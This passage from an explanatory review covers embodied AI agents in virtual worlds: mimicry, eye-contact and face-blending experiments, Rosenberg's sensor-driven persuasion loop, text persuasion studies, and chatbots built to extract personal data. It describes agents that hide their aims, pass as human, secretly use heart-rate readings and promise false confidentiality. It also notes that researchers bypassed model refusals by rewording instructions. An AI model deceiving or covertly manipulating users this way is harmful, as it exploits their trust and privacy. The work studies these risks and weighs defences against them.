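Knowing that a character is artificial does seem to weaken its effect. The actress had a stronger effect than the agent, and Slater's participants reacted less intensely than Milgram's. Several of Slater's participants said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. This took effort and didn't stop them from becoming stressed. The students whom Susanne humiliated also knew that she was an agent. Labelling a character as artificial would probably soften the effect of its abuse in a virtual world, but these results give no reason to think that a label would remove the effect.

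Knowing that a character is software also helps less when the harm it threatens is real. An electric shock or the disclosure of a secret hurts regardless of who or what causes it. If an agent passes as human, the user doesn't know it is software, and the results with the actress suggest that an outburst might then affect the user more. This is weak evidence, because the actress was physically in the room, unlike a person behind an avatar.

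The experiments are a poor test of whether people would leave. Participants had come by appointment for money or course credit, and a researcher was usually nearby. Seven of Slater's participants wanted to stop but kept going to the end, even though they had been told they could withdraw. A user at home has made no such agreement and can take off the headset. This protects her from a long ordeal but much less from a short one, because she has already heard the insult by the time she leaves. Blankendaal's storyteller was gone within a minute of starting to shout, and each of Susanne's humiliations took only a sentence or two. A user also loses more by leaving if her friends meet in that world.

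These experiments provide little evidence of how long the distress lasts, because researchers measured reactions during the encounter or shortly afterwards. They then explained to participants what had happened, and Slater's virtual woman reappeared to say that she was fine. The operator of an abusive agent would have no reason to reassure users. Blankendaal and colleagues warn that a virtual experience as frightening as a real one might carry similar risks, including post-traumatic stress disorder, but their experiment did not test this.

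### Why researchers build hostile characters

Blankendaal and colleagues wanted to train people such as police officers and tram drivers to calm aggressive members of the public. Role-play with actors is expensive, so trainees get little of it. Virtual training is of little use if the aggressor isn't frightening, so its designers have good reason to make him as convincing as they can. Susanne came from similar work on job interview training systems. Therapists can also use hostile characters in exposure therapy, where patients face what they fear under supervision.

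In the anti-bullying game FearNot!, virtual pupils bully one another and the child playing advises them between episodes, so the abuse isn't directed at the user. Other projects put the user in the victim's place. *Offenders become the victim in virtual reality* gave domestic-violence offenders the body of a virtual woman, and *Being the Victim of Intimate Partner Violence in Virtual Reality* compared seeing a scene of partner violence through the victim's eyes with watching it from outside.

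There is some evidence that experiences like these can affect people beyond the session. In one study, 40 men experienced a scene in a virtual bar in which a group of men sexually harassed a lone woman. Half experienced it only as one of the group, and the other half also experienced it as the woman. A week later, they took part in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment, in which three virtual men urged them to give shocks to a woman. Those who had been in the woman's place gave about half as many shocks as those who had only been in the group. A control group, which had seen only the empty bar, fell in between. The effect here was a good one, but it shows that a short virtual scene can influence behaviour a week later.

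Language models can now supply the conversation that these scripted characters lacked, and game characters built on them have already sworn at players. In the experiments, the researchers, not the characters, protected participants. Bosse and colleagues turned away people with heart conditions, obtained written consent and debriefed everyone afterwards. Someone could put the same virtual man in the bar of a public virtual world without taking any of these precautions.

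## Characters that copy a listener's movements and face

The hostile characters in those experiments insulted people openly. An embodied agent can also influence people in ways they don't notice. It can nod a few seconds after the user nods, hold her gaze without a break, or have a face that resembles hers because it was blended with her own. A text-only chatbot can echo her phrasing, but it can't do any of these things.

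People often copy each other's postures and gestures without realising it, and many psychologists believe that we like those who copy us. They call this the chameleon effect. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) tested whether software could produce this effect.

### The Digital Chameleons experiment

Sixty-nine students each put on a headset and saw the head and shoulders of a virtual person. For 195 seconds, this agent argued for a campus security policy that would require students to always carry their ID cards. Its speech was recorded, its lips moved with the loudness of the voice, and it blinked at random. The students knew it was software, according to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005).

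For half of the students, the agent repeated their head movements, including nods, turns and sideways tilts, four seconds later. For the other half, it repeated the previous participant's head movements, so both groups saw a head that moved like a real person's.

The students whom the agent copied found it more persuasive and more likeable. They also kept it in view, while some students in the other group turned their heads so far that they couldn't see it.

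*Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that Bailenson and Yee left eight students out of their analysis because the students had noticed the copying. The agent copied only half of the 69 students, so nearly a quarter of those who could have noticed did. Excluding them makes sense if the question is how copying affects people who are unaware of it. But an operator can't exclude users who notice, and if they react badly, copying benefits him less than the published comparison suggests.

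The comparison group may also have had an unusually off-putting agent. If one student turned away during the speech, the next student in that group saw the agent turn away from her while it was talking. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from students disliking this agent rather than liking the one that copied them.

### Why copying is easy in a headset

Bailenson, in *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments*, describes how shared virtual worlds handle movement. Copying needs very little beyond what such a world already does:

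1. Sensors measure how the user moves her head. The headset needs these measurements to draw the scene from the right viewpoint, so she can't withhold them and still use it.
2. Her equipment sends the measurements to the other users' machines, which use them to move her avatar. This happens about 60 times a second.
3. The agent's software stores the last few seconds of measurements.
4. After the chosen delay, it applies them to the agent's own head.

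The agent doesn't have to understand anything the user says or does, and the same routine works for any speech and any listener. Because of the second step, the operator may not even have to run the virtual world. An agent that logs in like an ordinary user should receive other people's head movements, since its machine needs them to draw their avatars. (The same measurements can help to identify a user, which is a separate danger.)

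Software can also copy a user in ways that a person would find hard to sustain. Bailenson mentions an agent that copies only some of the time, only while the user is talking, or with movements half the size of the user's.

A character can copy a user's head movements only if a device, such as a headset, tracks them. A newcomer who visits Second Life on a laptop steers her avatar with a keyboard and mouse, which don't measure how she holds her head. The man in the bar could copy her avatar, but he would need access to her webcam to copy her own head movements.

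### Full eye contact with several people at once

In an ordinary room, a speaker who looks at one listener 65% of the time can look at another for at most 35%. A virtual world removes this limit because each user's machine draws the scene separately, so the speaker can appear to look straight at each listener at the same time.

Bailenson summarises three experiments in which a presenter read a passage to two listeners, all wearing headsets. The presenter's avatar either looked directly at both listeners all the time or showed ordinary gaze. None of the listeners realised that the constant eye contact was artificial. Those who received it looked back at the presenter more often than those who received ordinary gaze, and the passage persuaded them more. The effect on persuasion was greater for women than for men.

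In these experiments a person presented, and the software changed only where the avatar seemed to look. An agent could presumably do the same, but the experiments didn't test one. Bailenson also worked on all three, so the finding would be more secure if an unconnected group had repeated it. Listening to one passage is also quite different from spending an evening with someone, because an unbroken stare makes most people uncomfortable sooner or later.

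Multiplied eye contact is useful only with a group. The man in the bar can already look at one woman for as long as he likes, but at a table of ten he could use it to make everyone feel he was speaking mainly to them. He would probably need help from the company that runs the virtual world, because the trick requires control over what each listener's machine displays. An outsider who logs a bot in through an ordinary account may not have that control.

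### A candidate with the voter's face

Bailenson and his colleagues also showed undergraduates a photograph of an unfamiliar candidate supposedly running for office in California. For some students, they had blended the candidate's face with the student's own. Under a variety of conditions, those students were more likely to say they would vote for the candidate.

Later experiments used real politicians, including George Bush and John Kerry, and the participants again didn't notice the blending. A commentator in Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* found the results interesting but thought they also showed how little a candidate's appearance can change votes. That seems right for famous politicians, since voters already know their party and record. But a newcomer to a virtual world has little besides appearance to judge a stranger by, so the finding is less reassuring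 there.

The experiments used still photographs of faces, so they did not test whether the effect holds for agents that move and talk. An operator would also need a picture of the user, since her avatar may look nothing like her. He could blend the agent's face with her avatar's instead, but the experiments don't show whether she would respond to a resemblance to a face she chose or designed.

### Attempts to repeat the copying result

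*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) describes two experiments with life-size characters on a projector screen. The character seemed to sit across the desk from the participant, and the two took turns describing photographs. Some characters copied the participant's head and upper-body movements after a delay. The others replayed one fixed recording, so that a participant who behaved oddly couldn't affect the next session.

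In the first experiment, 50 people each met one character that copied them and one that didn't. They reported somewhat more rapport with the one that copied, 0.69 against 0.63, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.02). The Bayes factor was only about three to one in favour of an effect. Copying made no significant difference to trust or to any of the other ratings, and with that many ratings, one result at this level of significance could easily be due to chance.

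Hale and Hamilton registered the design and analysis of a second experiment before running it, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis looks best afterwards. Forty people from Europe and East Asia each met four characters, two of which copied them. This time copying made no significant difference to liking, rapport or trust. In a maze game, participants also followed the characters' advice about 63% of the time, whether or not the character had copied them.

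Hale and Hamilton trust the second experiment more and think the first result may have been a false positive. They calculated that the second had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one's. Still, a first positive result often exaggerates the size of an effect, and the second experiment could have missed a smaller one. Average ratings of liking, rapport and trust were all higher for the characters that copied, by between one and five points out of 100. If real, an advantage of that size would hardly matter in a single conversation, but it might be useful to an operator whose agents talk to millions of people.

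These experiments didn't include a persuasive argument, so they don't directly test Bailenson and Yee's claim about persuasion. *Co-ordination of Head Nods* (Zhang and Healey, 2019) came closer. Its 54 participants listened to a speech about ID cards in a headset and answered the same questions about the speaker as Bailenson and Yee's students. In most sessions a person in the same room gave the speech, and software controlled how the speaker's avatar nodded. Listeners agreed slightly more when the avatar copied their nods than when it showed the speaker's real ones (p = 0.031). But copying did not do significantly better than replaying the previous listener's nods, which was the comparison in the original experiment. Zhang and Healey call their evidence weak because they made so many comparisons.

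Zhang, in *Coordination of Nods in Dialogue*, also reports an experiment with an agent in place of a person's avatar. Copying didn't improve people's ratings of the agent. Zhang suspects that copying works only alongside enough other nonverbal cues, and that the agent gave too few. This explanation came after the result, so it needs its own test. If it is correct, copying could improve people's ratings of better-animated agents.

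The wider evidence is just as mixed. Zhang and Healey list three later studies that found the effect and three that didn't consistently reproduce it, including an earlier one of their own. They count a study by Verberne and colleagues among those that found the effect, but Hale and Hamilton point out that copying increased liking and trust for only one of its two characters.

The effect of copying between people is also in doubt. In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, 180 women met a person who either copied them or did the reverse. How close they felt to that person, and how willing they were to donate or help, depended more on their own empathy than on the copying.

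Zhang and Healey found that in ordinary speech, listeners make more fast nods than speakers do. An agent that copies its listener's nods while giving a speech therefore nods like a listener, so natural nodding may be a better strategy than copying. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues gave a virtual character both fast nods and copied ones and found a positive effect, but it is hard to tell which kind of nod was responsible because they were combined.

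### When people notice, and when they dislike it

How often people notice depends partly on the delay:

| Experiment | Delay | People who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Bailenson and Yee | 4 seconds | 8 of about 35 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first experiment | 1 second | 11 of 36 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first experiment | 3 seconds | 1 of 26 |
| Hale and Hamilton, second experiment | 3 seconds | 8 of 48 |

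The participants in the last row met two characters that copied them, so they had two chances to notice. Nobody had warned any of these people to look out for copying. So few of Hale and Hamilton's participants noticed that the researchers could not analyse how noticing changed people's opinion of the character, which is what an operator would most need to know.

The direction of the copying also affects how users respond. Suppose a user tilts her head to her right. An agent facing her can tilt towards the same side of the room, as a mirror would, or it can tilt to its own right, which is called anatomical copying and looks to her like the opposite side. In *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*, people wearing a headset talked to a virtual man who either copied their head movements after two seconds, in one of these two ways, or replayed someone else's. Anatomical copying made people feel worse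 about the interaction, which is the opposite of what psychologists expect from mirroring.

Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) found in *Detecting digital chameleons* that people notice mirroring more often than other kinds of copying. An operator who chooses mirroring because people are more likely to enjoy it therefore also runs a greater risk that they will notice the agent's copying. Small errors can also spoil the effect. When Hale and Hamilton tried out their characters, copied upward tilts of the head looked unnatural, and they had to remove them.

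Copying may be more useful for passing as human than for winning arguments. Bailenson and colleagues also gave people a very reduced version of the Turing test, in which they had to tell another person from a computer agent by a single kind of movement. They did worse than chance when the agent copied their movements, evidently because they took it for the person. A user in a virtual world has many more cues, including speech, so she would probably be harder to fool. But the result suggests that movement that responds to the user helps a figure seem human, and an agent can produce it without understanding her.

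### Whether a body makes an argument more persuasive

The copying and eye-contact experiments do not show that having a body makes an agent more persuasive, because every participant saw a body and the researchers varied only how it moved or where it looked. Even if copying makes an agent more convincing than unrelated movements do, the same speech might work as well or better without a visible agent. The meta-analysis on the "persona effect" mentioned earlier is a reason not to assume that a body helps.

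A direct test would present the same argument by a language model to some people as text, to others as speech and to others through an embodied agent. The wording would have to stay the same, since an agent that improvises might find better arguments. The speech group is essential because a human voice can have an effect without a body, as it did on the quiz players mentioned earlier. Asking people afterwards what the argument was would also help, because a moving face may either hold their attention or distract them from what is being said.

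The best evidence so far that bodily behaviour can change opinions comes from experiments on eye contact with human speakers. The evidence for copying head movements is weaker, and any effect is probably small. Both kinds of experiment lasted a single session, so they can't show what an agent might achieve by practising on the same user every evening. An operator may not need these techniques, since language models can already change people's opinions in plain text.

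## Virtual spokespeople that sell and campaign

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, expects companies and governments to use language models to persuade people through characters with bodies, which he calls virtual spokespeople. He built an early augmented-reality system, which lays virtual objects over the real world, and in 2005 he filed a patent application for conversational advertising. His warning is a prediction based on what sensors and language models can already do, and the best relevant experiments used characters without bodies.

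### The couple in the coffeehouse

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion*, imagines a user sitting in a virtual coffeehouse while a couple at the next table tell each other how much they like their new car. Both are agents, and software has chosen their age, ethnicity, clothes and way of speaking to appeal to this user. If her pupils widen when they mention horsepower, they talk more about performance. If her blood pressure rises when they mention self-driving, they drop the subject. They never speak to her, and she believes she has overheard two satisfied customers.

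In a more aggressive version, the agent starts a conversation with her, as the man in the bar does. It may also copy her movements or have a face blended with hers. Rosenberg argued in an article for VentureBeat that people's usual scepticism of advertisements doesn't protect them from a salesman who looks like any other user. The agent can also keep records, and over weeks it could learn whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on her insecurities works best.

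A government could use the same method for political ends by having the couple discuss a rumour about a candidate instead of a car. Opponents would struggle to respond, because there would be no public advertisement to rebut and each listener might hear a different story.

### The feedback loop

Rosenberg explains the danger with control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system towards a goal. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature its owner wants and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Rosenberg puts the user in the place of the room:

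1. The operator sets a target, such as a purchase or a belief.
2. Sensors, or the user's own replies, give a reading of how she is reacting.
3. The software works out the gap between the reading and the target.
4. It chooses the remark or gesture that it expects to narrow the gap.
5. It takes a new reading and starts again.

As Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, points out, people usually call this a conversation.

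In an invented example, the man in the bar is a software agent selling a plot of virtual land. The agent scores the newcomer's interest from 0 to 100, based on how quickly she answers and how much she says. She starts at 30, and the agent will ask for the money when she reaches 70. To persuade her, it can say that the plot is cheap, that it will be gone by tomorrow, or that her new friends live next door.

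| Remark | Approach | Interest afterwards | Change | Gap to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 32 | +2 | 38 |
| 2 | Gone by tomorrow | 27 | −5 | 43 |
| 3 | Friends next door | 39 | +12 | 31 |
| 4 | Friends next door | 50 | +11 | 20 |
| 5 | Friends next door | 60 | +10 | 10 |
| 6 | Friends next door | 70 | +10 | 0 |

The agent uses its first three remarks to try different approaches, then sticks to what worked. A fixed advertisement can't switch, so if it praised the price and added 2 points each time, she would be at 42 after six showings. But a fixed advertisement about the friends next door would have beaten the agent, because it would have reached 70 in four showings without wasting any on the other approaches.

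So the loop is most useful when people differ a lot in what persuades them and the operator can't tell in advance what will work on whom. If one approach works best on nearly everyone, an operator can find it by testing once and then use it on everybody.

The loop also depends on the agent reading its listener correctly. No sensor measures interest in a plot of land, so the agent has to infer it from signs that can mislead. Pupils widen in dim light as well as in excitement, and a racing heart can mean delight or annoyance. An agent that misreads its listener will pursue the wrong approach as if it were right.

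### When the surroundings adapt instead

An operator could also change only the bar around the woman. In *Discussing the Risks of Adaptive Virtual Environments for User Autonomy*, Drey and Rukzio (2020) describe two such cases, which they call worst-case scenarios.

In the first, an employee wears a headset and uses design software that tracks his hands, feet, head and gaze and estimates his abilities. The software reports its estimates to his managers, who may promote or demote him. It also gives him only tasks that suit his present skills. The company benefits, but he never gets a task difficult enough to teach him anything, and he may not know why.

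In the second case, companies and governments use similar profiles to choose the news and other content each person sees. People prefer the personalised version, so independent newspapers go bankrupt, and eventually nobody has an uncensored source to compare with their own version.

The loop is the same as Rosenberg's, except that the software adjusts the scene instead of a character's next remark. This may be harder to spot than a stranger who keeps mentioning land, because the user won't know about a notice that the software never showed her.

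### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or a language model, without being told which, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

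| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved beyond the comparison group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them came back, practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

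In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for this charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at telling when a partner had made things up.

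An agent that talks at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute would need two minutes to say 294 words, and few people in a bar would listen for that long. The human rivals, who had to type, would also be faster if they could speak. An embodied agent might therefore lose much of its lead over a good salesperson, but it would still be far cheaper than canvassers, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour.

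The AI also won without pretending to be anyone's friend. The researchers had told it to argue with facts and evidence, so these results provide little evidence about the slowly built friendship that the man in the bar relies on. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they persuaded, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

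When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation. An agent that meets the same user every evening could try to renew its influence, but the experiments did not test that.

### Selling books in a chat

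Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could steer purchases, also in text. They let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one.

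The instruction to sell therefore had a large effect here, while conversation alone had little. Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. However, only a free book was at stake, and people probably resist harder when they are spending their own money on land or a car.

### Whether tailoring adds much

Rosenberg's agents are dangerous largely because they adapt to each listener, but earlier experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that adapting to a personal profile adds very little persuasive power. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain chat with language models about politics. Some models used the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also used data such as age, gender and party. On average, this information made them only 0.43 points more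 persuasive on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

One approach seems to work best on most people, at least on political questions, so an agent has little to discover about each person. Fundraising results are less clear. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale? (2026)* found that personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different sort of person from the recipient did worse than generic ones, so an operator with poor data could raise less by tailoring.

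But a profile is fixed before the conversation starts, while Rosenberg's agent responds to what happens during it. Other results from the 2025 experiments support him a little. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message written by the same model, which is roughly the comparison between an agent and an advertisement. The conversation also gave people more to read, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

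Working only in text and without sensors, the researchers also built something close to the fourth step of the loop. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the most promising one. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already refined.

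### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the full loop. Twenty-four people wearing headsets each held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. The chatbot had no body because the researchers thought an avatar would make the results harder to interpret. In two of the conversations, the headset sent the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. The chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state of mind and adapt to it without mentioning the signals.

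During the first two conversations, the participants didn't know about this. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with readings and 26% of those without. The shift was 0.57 points larger on a seven-point scale with the readings, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07.

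It isn't clear that the chatbot was more persuasive because it read the user, since in the comparison conversations it lacked both the readings and the instructions to adapt. There was no control in which the chatbot had the same instructions but received another person's heart rate, much like the agents in the copying experiments that replayed another participant's head movements. The chatbot was also more assertive when it had the readings, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, and assertiveness alone might have made it more persuasive.

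Even so, an operator doesn't need to understand why the technique works to use it. If a larger experiment with the missing control confirmed the result, it would strongly support Rosenberg, since Wei and colleagues used only the sensors built into a headset on the market.

### Labels, stated aims and training

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults had a short text conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

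- Without any label, people moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale.
- With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, they moved 13.1 points.
- With the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, they moved 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to AI even without it. A label could make more difference to someone who meets an agent that passes as human in a virtual world, but the effect may still be small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was a machine or a person.

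Disclosing the chatbot's aim worked much better, but it may work less well once people have seen many such notices. It also relies on operators to describe the aim honestly, and they have a reason not to, because people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign.

Commercial disclosure has worked less well. When Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The results may differ because shoppers see "Sponsored" so often that they have stopped reacting to it, whereas few people have read a chatbot's instructions to manipulate them.

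Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors halfway through. The chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but how far opinions moved did not clearly change. Since the announcement always came at the same point, fatigue or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew about the signals but couldn't tell how the chatbot was using them.

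Training users is another possible defence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose between replies, and some of the examples involve manipulation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then chatted with a text agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

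The tutorial reduced the odds of giving in by 42%, so if half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and participants knew they wouldn't lose any real money. They also met the agent soon after the tutorial, so the experiment can't show how long the protection lasts. The training doesn't seem very selective, since trained people gave in less often to the charity as well as to the agent that only wanted their money. It might therefore make newcomers resist helpful agents as well as dishonest ones.

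### Two objections

Salespeople have always adjusted their pitch to the customer, and online advertisers constantly test which version of an advertisement sells best. Rosenberg argues that virtual spokespeople differ because software can detect expressions too brief for people to see and faint changes in the colour of a face. This argument is weak unless detecting these signals makes the software more persuasive, and so far only the small experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that it might.

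A better reply is that a company can't afford to have a skilled salesperson spend four evenings with every newcomer, but it could afford an agent that does. And unlike a customer in a car showroom, the user in the coffeehouse doesn't know that anyone is selling.

The other objection is that few people spend time in virtual worlds. In *Addressing Hateful and Misleading Content in the Metaverse* (2023), Trauthig and Woolley accepted that this made virtual worlds unattractive to propagandists. They expected this to change because large technology companies were investing in virtual worlds, and they pointed out that governments can impose a technology that consumers haven't chosen. In China's Shandong province, Communist Party members had to put on headsets and enter a virtual room, where they answered questions about party theory and their daily lives.

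The strength of the objection depends on the world. Second Life has only tens of thousands of people online at a time. Roblox reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, but most play on phones, computers or consoles, which don't measure pupils or heart rate. An agent would therefore get the fewest such readings in the worlds with the largest audiences, and would have to rely mainly on what people write, say and do. But Rosenberg's loop doesn't need a virtual world. An agent that appears as a face on an ordinary video call could run it using the person's webcam, and Rosenberg expects operators to use webcams this way.

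### Who uses such agents now

Parts of what Rosenberg describes are already in use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and that covert influence operations use it similarly on the public. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations.

Some sales agents have bodies. In June 2025, AI-driven doubles of the Chinese entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold goods for more than six hours in a livestream on a platform owned by the technology company Baidu. The doubles spoke to an entire audience at once, so they were more like television presenters than like the couple in the coffeehouse.

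None of these examples combines a virtual body, a hidden sponsor and an assessment of each listener. An operator who did combine them would have good reason to keep this secret, because the method works best when users mistake the agent for another customer. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many such agents exist.

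## Agents that draw out personal information

An operator who wants to defraud a user, or tailor a sales pitch to her, first has to learn something about her. An agent can ask her questions, and if she wears a headset, software can also infer personal details from her movements. Researchers have tested these methods separately. The main experiment on asking questions used only text, and the experiments on movement did not involve an agent.

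### Chatbots built to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots with hidden instructions to find out about the people using them. They analysed conversations with 502 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person chatted with one bot about whatever they liked, believing the researchers only wanted to know what they thought of the experience.

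There were four kinds of chatbot:

- The benign one simply chatted.
- The direct one kept asking for personal information.
- The helpful one answered the user's question first and then asked for personal information.
- The friendly one did the same, but it also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

Each kind ran on three language models, making 12 chatbots with 40 to 45 users each. The researchers used software to count the personal details in every conversation, in 103 categories ranging from names to credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed closely with the software's (Cohen's kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

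People told the benign chatbot almost nothing about themselves. They told the direct and helpful chatbots the most, with no significant difference between the two. They told the friendly one more than the benign one but less than the other two. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. Some also mentioned their income or health conditions.

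Another 50 people saw an optional form asking for similar details, supposedly to personalise a chatbot. Only 24% of them entered anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a prying chatbot. The comparison overstates the chatbots' effectiveness a little, because the form asked for everything at once, before people had got anything in return. But conversation also brought out things that no form would ask about. One person who wanted honeymoon advice told the friendly chatbot how old the couple were when they met and, without their mother's agreement, that she still opposed the marriage.

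### Why the friendly chatbot mattered

Zhan and colleagues call the friendly chatbot's strategy the clear winner because people noticed less and lied less, even though it collected fewer details than the direct and helpful chatbots. Users thought the friendly chatbot posed less of a privacy risk than the other two prying chatbots, and they did not trust it significantly less than the benign one. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot, 19% with the helpful one and none with the friendly one.

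The researchers could check some answers against Prolific's records. In a sample of participants, they confirmed that 40 had given false details: 16 to the direct chatbot, 17 to the helpful one, four to the friendly one and three to the benign one. The three prying chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, so the friendly one did not escape lies simply by asking less. (The benign one rarely asked, which gave people little to lie about.)

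The researchers could check only a few of the answers, so it is still unclear which chatbot collected the most true information. Keeping the user comfortable may matter more to a fraudster than getting a few extra details, because a user who enjoyed the conversation may come back and say more instead of leaving, as someone who feels interrogated is likely to do. The experiment did not test this because it covered only one session.

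The friendly chatbot may also have drawn out more personal information because its questions followed from what people were already talking about, while the others often changed the subject. When one person asked the helpful chatbot for advice on changing jobs, it asked for their name and age. Better-timed questions might have achieved much of the same effect without any stories or sympathy.

By the distinctions drawn earlier, the promise of confidentiality was a lie, since the chatbot existed to pass information on. The sympathy was closer to manipulation because it made people less inclined to ask what would happen to their information, though it contained no false claim about that.

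This required little skill. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data, but the researchers got past the refusal by writing different instructions, without retraining the models. The largest of the three models collected the most data, though people complained that it asked too many questions. All three are weak by current standards. Newer models would probably converse better, but their safeguards may be harder to bypass.

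Zhan and colleagues suggest software that warns people when they reveal something personal, or stops them from sending it. They recognise that the software would have to judge whether a disclosure suits its context, and a sympathetic conversation can seem like the right place to talk about one's health.

### What a virtual world adds

Everyone in this experiment typed into a plain text box and knew a chatbot was answering. A few found the friendly chatbot's stories inauthentic, and one pointed out that an AI had no need for the information. An agent that passes as human avoids this objection, because people expect a new acquaintance to ask where they live and what they do.

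The man in the bar can also spread his questions over several evenings, so that no single conversation feels like an interrogation. Between conversations, he can note when the newcomer logs in and whom she meets, as bots that secretly watch residents could. If she uses voice chat with him, he hears her accent and anyone else in the room.

These advantages are plausible, but the experiment does not show that people would reveal more personal information to an embodied agent. Some may find it easier to confide in a text-only agent because it has no face looking back at them.

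Users can lie about their age or refuse to give their name, as many of the participants did, but they cannot easily disguise the height and movements that a headset records.

### Recognising people by their movements

People can sometimes recognise their friends by movement alone. In a 1977 experiment, six participants did so 38% of the time from only eight moving points attached to the body. A headset tracks three points, the head and two hand controllers, but it measures their angle as well as their position.

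In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (2023), Vivek Nair and others used recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. According to the updated text of *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022), software identified the right player from 100 seconds of movement with 94.33% accuracy. An earlier study had reached 95% with 511 people and five minutes of data from each.

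Identifying someone here means recognising a player the software already has on record. Her movements do not reveal her name, but if she once tells the man in the bar her surname while wearing a headset, an operator who keeps the recording could later recognise her from her movements under a different name and avatar. Changing accounts, the usual way to get rid of an unwanted acquaintance in a virtual world, might then no longer work.

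An agent in a virtual bar would probably identify people by their movements less accurately than the 94% achieved with *Beat Saber* players. The game has everyone make the same kind of vigorous movement, which should make players easier to compare than people who are standing around talking. An agent that logs in as an ordinary visitor also receives less precise data on other users' movements than the company that runs the world.

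### Game rooms that reveal traits

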